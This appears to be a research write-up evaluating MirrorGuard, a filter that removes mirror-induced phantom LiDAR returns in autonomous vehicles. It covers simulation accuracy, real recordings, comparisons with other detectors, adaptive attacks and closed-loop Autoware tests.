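In the example above, the virtual sensor is at (11, 11). Its distance to the corner of the parked car is √(6² + 16²) = 17.1 m, the same as the distance to the phantom. The simulator then needs to:

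1. Keep a return from the virtual sensor only if its ray crosses the mirror.
2. Put the return at the same distance on the matching ray of the real sensor.
3. Delete the phantom point if a real object in front of the mirror blocks that ray, and delete any direct returns from behind the mirror.
4. Set the brightness of the phantom and mirror, and record the origin of every return.

The simulated geometry is accurate. Bouferroum and colleagues applied the same reflection law to a real indoor scan and compared the result with a scan that included a mirror. The measured returns around the phantom were typically 6 cm from the nearest simulated return.

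The brightness model is less certain. Based on the real attack recordings, the simulator multiplies the brightness of the reflected object by 0.14 and makes the mirror surface 8.6 times as bright as its surroundings. However, 0.14 is the ratio of the phantom's brightness to that of its surroundings, and the simulator uses it as the ratio of the phantom's brightness to that of the reflected object. If the real object was only half as bright as those surroundings, the correct multiplier would be 0.28.

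The multiplier's value could matter a lot, because raising it from 0.14 to 0.30 reduced the average share of phantom returns that MirrorGuard removed from 98.7% to 81.6%. The measurement of the phantom's brightness is also coarse, because its typical value in the real recordings was the lowest the sensor can report above zero.

### Results on simulated and real data

Recall here is the share of phantom returns that the filter removed. Precision is the share of removed returns that belonged to a phantom.

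| | Simulated drives | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | 18 | 9 |
| Scored scans | 296 | 224 |
| Recall | 98.65% | 96.31% |
| Precision | 98.88% | 98.30% |
| Lowest recall in any scene or recording | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Lowest precision in any scene or recording | 97.7% | 94.2% |

The simulated and real scans differ in ways that favour the simulation. Simulated recall was calculated only on scans with at least 100 phantom returns, while one real recording has about 8 per scan. Including every simulated scan with a phantom lowers recall only slightly, to 98.37%. The simulated drives also use only the largest of the three mirrors. Recall was 96.6% on the three real recordings with that mirror, so mirror size explains little of the gap.

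MirrorGuard sets two of its thresholds from the first six seconds of a drive. The thresholds from the simulator and the real sensor differed by more than a factor of two, but both gave the same recall and precision on the real recordings. The group also halved and doubled each of 55 other settings. For 45 of them, neither score changed by more than 1.05 percentage points, provided that the filter could still start. The result doesn't depend on finely tuned thresholds, at least at this site.

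### Where the simulation misled

The group compared MirrorGuard with five published detectors that learn to label individual returns. All five found at least 96.6% of the phantom returns in simulated drives left out of their training data. The table shows the results on the real recordings, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Trained on real data: recall | Trained on real data: precision | Trained on simulated data: recall | Trained on simulated data: precision |
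|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 55.8% | 34.8% | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| PointNet | 47.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% | 0.7% |
| WeatherNet | 70.2% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| SalsaNext | 88.8% | 99.2% | 56.1% | 0.9% |
| LMNet | 98.4% | 97.2% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

After training on simulated data, SalsaNext deleted roughly 6,000 genuine returns per scan, about 110 for every phantom return it found. All the simulated training data came from one junction with CARLA's artificial surfaces, so the detectors may have learned details that don't exist on a real road. A test on new simulated drives couldn't reveal this problem, because those drives shared the same artificial details. MirrorGuard relies mainly on geometry, which the simulator reproduces well.

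The other detectors came much closer to MirrorGuard when they were trained on real data. Each trained on seven recordings, used an eighth to set its threshold and was tested on the ninth. On average, none matched MirrorGuard on both recall and precision, but SalsaNext and LMNet each beat it on both measures in one of their three training runs. Both did worse when the training data left out the mirror angle used in the test. On the 30- and 60-degree recordings, LMNet's recall fell to 50.0% and SalsaNext's to 60.9%, while MirrorGuard's was 96.6%.

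Simulation also gave a misleading picture of which parts of MirrorGuard matter. The group removed one part at a time and repeated the tests.

| Part removed | Real recall | Real precision | Simulated recall | Simulated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Opacity test | 96.3% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| All brightness tests | 89.2% | 97.8% | 79.6% | 98.6% |
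| Tracking when a check fails | 94.1% | 98.7% | 85.7% | 99.4% |

In simulation, removing the opacity test made no difference, so a developer might have deleted it to save computing time. On real data, deleting it would have raised the share of wrong removals from 1.7% to 4.4%. The opacity test does work in simulation, but its effect is hidden when the other checks are also running. Adding it to the first test alone raised precision from 60.5% to 95.5% in simulation and from 58.4% to 90.6% on real data.

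The brightness tests added 19 percentage points of recall in simulation but only 7 on real data. Tracking also seemed more important in simulation, mainly because of one scene. Without tracking, recall fell from 99.8% to 63.7% in the 30-degree scene with a parked car, but by less than 3 points in each of the other five scenes.

In attack-free driving, MirrorGuard removed nothing in simulation, but in two real city recordings totalling 46 seconds, it removed returns from dark, genuine objects three times. None of these objects was in the vehicle's path, and MirrorGuard kept all 64,006 returns from objects that were. Three events are too few to estimate a reliable hourly rate, but the simulated result was clearly too optimistic.

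### Why older defences missed the phantoms

The group also tested the checks used by CARLO and ADoPT on 191 real phantom objects, each with at least 10 labelled returns. Neither check flagged any phantom when the box fitted tightly around its returns. When the box was the size of a whole car, CARLO's check flagged two.

CARLO misses the phantom because it is the reflection of a solid car, so no rays appear to pass through it. ADoPT misses it because it moves smoothly as the vehicle approaches, which makes it consistent with earlier scans.

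Shadow-Catcher's check couldn't separate phantoms from real cars. At one setting, it flagged 68% of the phantoms and 100% of the genuine simulated cars used for comparison. A detector that looks for unusually bright returns would also fail, because the mirror phantoms were dark. On the real recordings, a score based on high brightness had an AUC of 0.132, far worse than guessing.

Bouferroum and colleagues rebuilt all three checks from the published descriptions and had to estimate some settings. They gave ADoPT's check perfect information about how objects moved, which should have helped it. The three defences were designed for laser attacks, so these results don't justify rejecting them for that use.

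### Brighter phantoms and other adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows MirrorGuard would try to make the phantom brighter. The group first looked at a real reflection of a white car, but the phantom was only 0.135 times as bright as its surroundings. They then brightened the phantom returns in software.

When the phantom was about twice as bright as recorded, recall fell to 81.6% in simulation and 89.3% on the real recordings. MirrorGuard's recall without any brightness tests was 79.6% and 89.2%, so **doubling the brightness removed nearly all the benefit of those tests**. A likely reason is that MirrorGuard, when adding neighbouring dark returns to the phantom, accepts only those up to 0.30 times as bright as their background. Doubling the phantom's brightness raises this ratio to about 0.28 to 0.34, which can exceed the limit.

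For still brighter phantoms, the group recommends turning the brightness tests off. Without them, recall on real recordings stayed at 89.2% with phantoms up to 100 times brighter, but this version leaves about three times as many returns from an ordinary phantom as the full version does (10.8% instead of 3.7%).

Adding brightness to the real recordings did not change the number of phantom returns. A brighter reflected object could also add returns that would otherwise be too faint to detect. Reflecting a road sign, which sends back much more laser light than a car, would test the effects of brighter returns and additional returns together.

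The attacker could also place the phantom beside a real object and hope that MirrorGuard deletes both. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's returns and 1.2% of a car's. The attacker could instead show the phantom only briefly. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in two of ten simulated drives with the mirror at 45 or 60 degrees, because the phantom appeared in only three scans. Autoware's tracker reported those phantoms at most once, so they might not have stopped the vehicle.

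### Closed-loop driving

To see whether the remaining phantom returns affected driving, the group connected CARLA to Autoware. The vehicle turned at a junction, past a mirror that reflected it. The group chose mirror angles of 45 and 60 degrees because, at this junction, those angles kept the phantom in view long enough and left the road clear. The last column comes from extra runs in which another car followed the vehicle.

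| Condition | Stops at 45° | Stops at 60° | Rear-end crashes at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirror, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Mirror present, reflection off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Attack, no defence | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Attack, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The second row is a control, which shows that the vehicle stopped because of the reflection and not because it detected the board. The defence didn't slow the vehicle, whose typical lowest speed was about 2.0 m/s, the same as without an attack.

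MirrorGuard removed 98.9% of the phantom returns at 45 degrees. Between 22 and 40 remained across each whole drive, too few for Autoware to track as an object. The defence also prevented stops in 10 further drives with a phantom about twice as bright. The version without brightness tests prevented stops in another 10 drives at about 3.6 times the recorded brightness.

Yahia and colleagues had already made a real vehicle, driving at 8 km/h under Autoware, stop for a mirror phantom. Nobody has repeated that experiment with MirrorGuard switched on, so the evidence that it prevents needless stops comes entirely from simulation.

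### How much weight the real results can bear

All nine attack recordings came from one Ouster OS1-128 on one campus, in dry weather and at low speed. The city recordings came from another OS1-128. In simulation, recall stayed above 97% with 32, 64 and 128 lasers, but changing the number of lasers doesn't reproduce another manufacturer's brightness scale or noise. The group leaves to future work tests with glass buildings and wet roads, which create natural reflections.

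The hand labels are another source of uncertainty. Bouferroum and colleagues counted every unlabelled return as genuine. If a labeller overlooked part of a phantom, the measured precision would be too low if MirrorGuard removed that part, and the measured recall would be too high if it didn't. MirrorGuard's developers made the labels themselves, and the paper doesn't report how closely two independent labellers would agree.

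The simulated and real results are also not fully independent, because the simulator's two brightness values came from the real recordings. The group based the limits for one of the two extra rules on the published mirror attack. With both extra rules removed, recall on the real recordings falls from 96.3% to 94.1%, so the rules don't account for most of the result.

Yahia, Alla and Loscri helped to create both the original attack and MirrorGuard, the proposed defence. This gave the group access to recordings from an earlier study, which were unlikely to have been arranged to suit the defence. But the attack recordings aren't public, so other researchers can't check the labels or run a competing defence on the same scans. A stronger test would come from a separate group using another LiDAR model and a clean mirror, without a white board, aimed at a bright object.
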